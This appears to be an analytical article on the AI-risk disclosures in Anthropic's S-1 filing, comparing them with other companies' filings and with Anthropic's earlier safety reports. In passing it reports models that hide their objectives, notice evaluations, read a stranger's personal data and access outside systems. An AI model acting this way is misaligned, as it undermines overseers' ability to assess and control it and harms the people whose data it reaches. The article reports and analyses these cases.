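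The day before the shares began trading, a coalition attacked this image in a statement that the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Anthropic's conduct is harder to defend if it believes its own warning, so their criticism doesn't require the warning to be insincere.

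Marketing explains some parts of the warning about safety research better than others. The claim that models do a growing share of the research is good advertising because it suggests that Anthropic will improve its products quickly. But a company that markets itself as safe gains little by telling customers that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and even less by describing how one of them read a stranger's personal information. Those disclosures are easier to explain as legal caution, honesty or both.

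### What other companies have written

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, wrote far fewer pages of risk factors than Anthropic, although its business also includes rockets and satellites. The same securities law applied to both companies, so the law can't fully explain why Anthropic wrote so much.

Some of Anthropic's wording is standard in the industry. Carpenter quotes a sentence that begins "AI algorithms may be flawed", the same words Microsoft used in its annual report in 2018 when it warned that flawed algorithms and biased data could harm its reputation. Alphabet warned in its annual report for the same year that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and hurt its brands and revenue. Anthropic's sentence similarly covers errors, offensive output and ethical concerns, so investors learn little from it about Anthropic in particular.

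Those Microsoft and Alphabet warnings concern products and services. If a translation program makes an offensive mistake, a customer may complain and alert the company. The failure Anthropic describes would occur in the research meant to find problems, so it could prevent the company from learning about other problems. A company has no reason to write such a warning unless its models do some of its safety research.

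The danger probably isn't specific to Anthropic. METR's assessment earlier in 2026 also covered agents that Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If another developer uses its models in safety research but doesn't warn investors of the risk, it may consider the risk too small to matter to them, or it may only have chosen different wording. Comparing companies by their risk factors would wrongly make the one that disclosed more look more dangerous.

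### What Anthropic had already published

Most of the warning was not new to people who followed Anthropic closely. The Straits Times had published Reuters' account of the draft prospectus on September 29, and Anthropic had discussed nearly all the dangers elsewhere:

| Subject | Before the public filing | In the S-1 or its amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to safety research | In April, Anthropic gave altered research results as an example of the threat | It told investors that misaligned behaviour "could undermine" the research |
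| Measuring alignment | In August, it warned that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed | It warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Flaws in later models | In June, it described misalignment compounding until people lose control | It described flaws that are hard to detect or fix, and the effect on its products |
| Access to outside systems | It disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth later | It disclosed all four to investors |
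| Faster progress | In August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two | In November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |

Anthropic's confidence has also declined, with each document giving less reassurance than the one before. One of the main claims in an earlier Risk Report was that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. By August, the leading claim was that strong covert capabilities were unlikely, and in October Anthropic told investors that measuring alignment might become harder. The claims differ in scope, so the comparison is imprecise.

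Investors who read only the S-1 would also miss the "low" rating for misalignment risk that Axios reported in August. A Risk Report and an S-1 are likely to err in different directions. Anthropic has an incentive to find the risk acceptable in a Risk Report, where it has to justify continuing to develop and use its models, and to mention every danger in an S-1. Facts that appear in both, such as the intrusions, are therefore more credible than the tone of either document.

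The most important new information, the warning about the threshold, came in the amendment, 17 days before the shares began trading.
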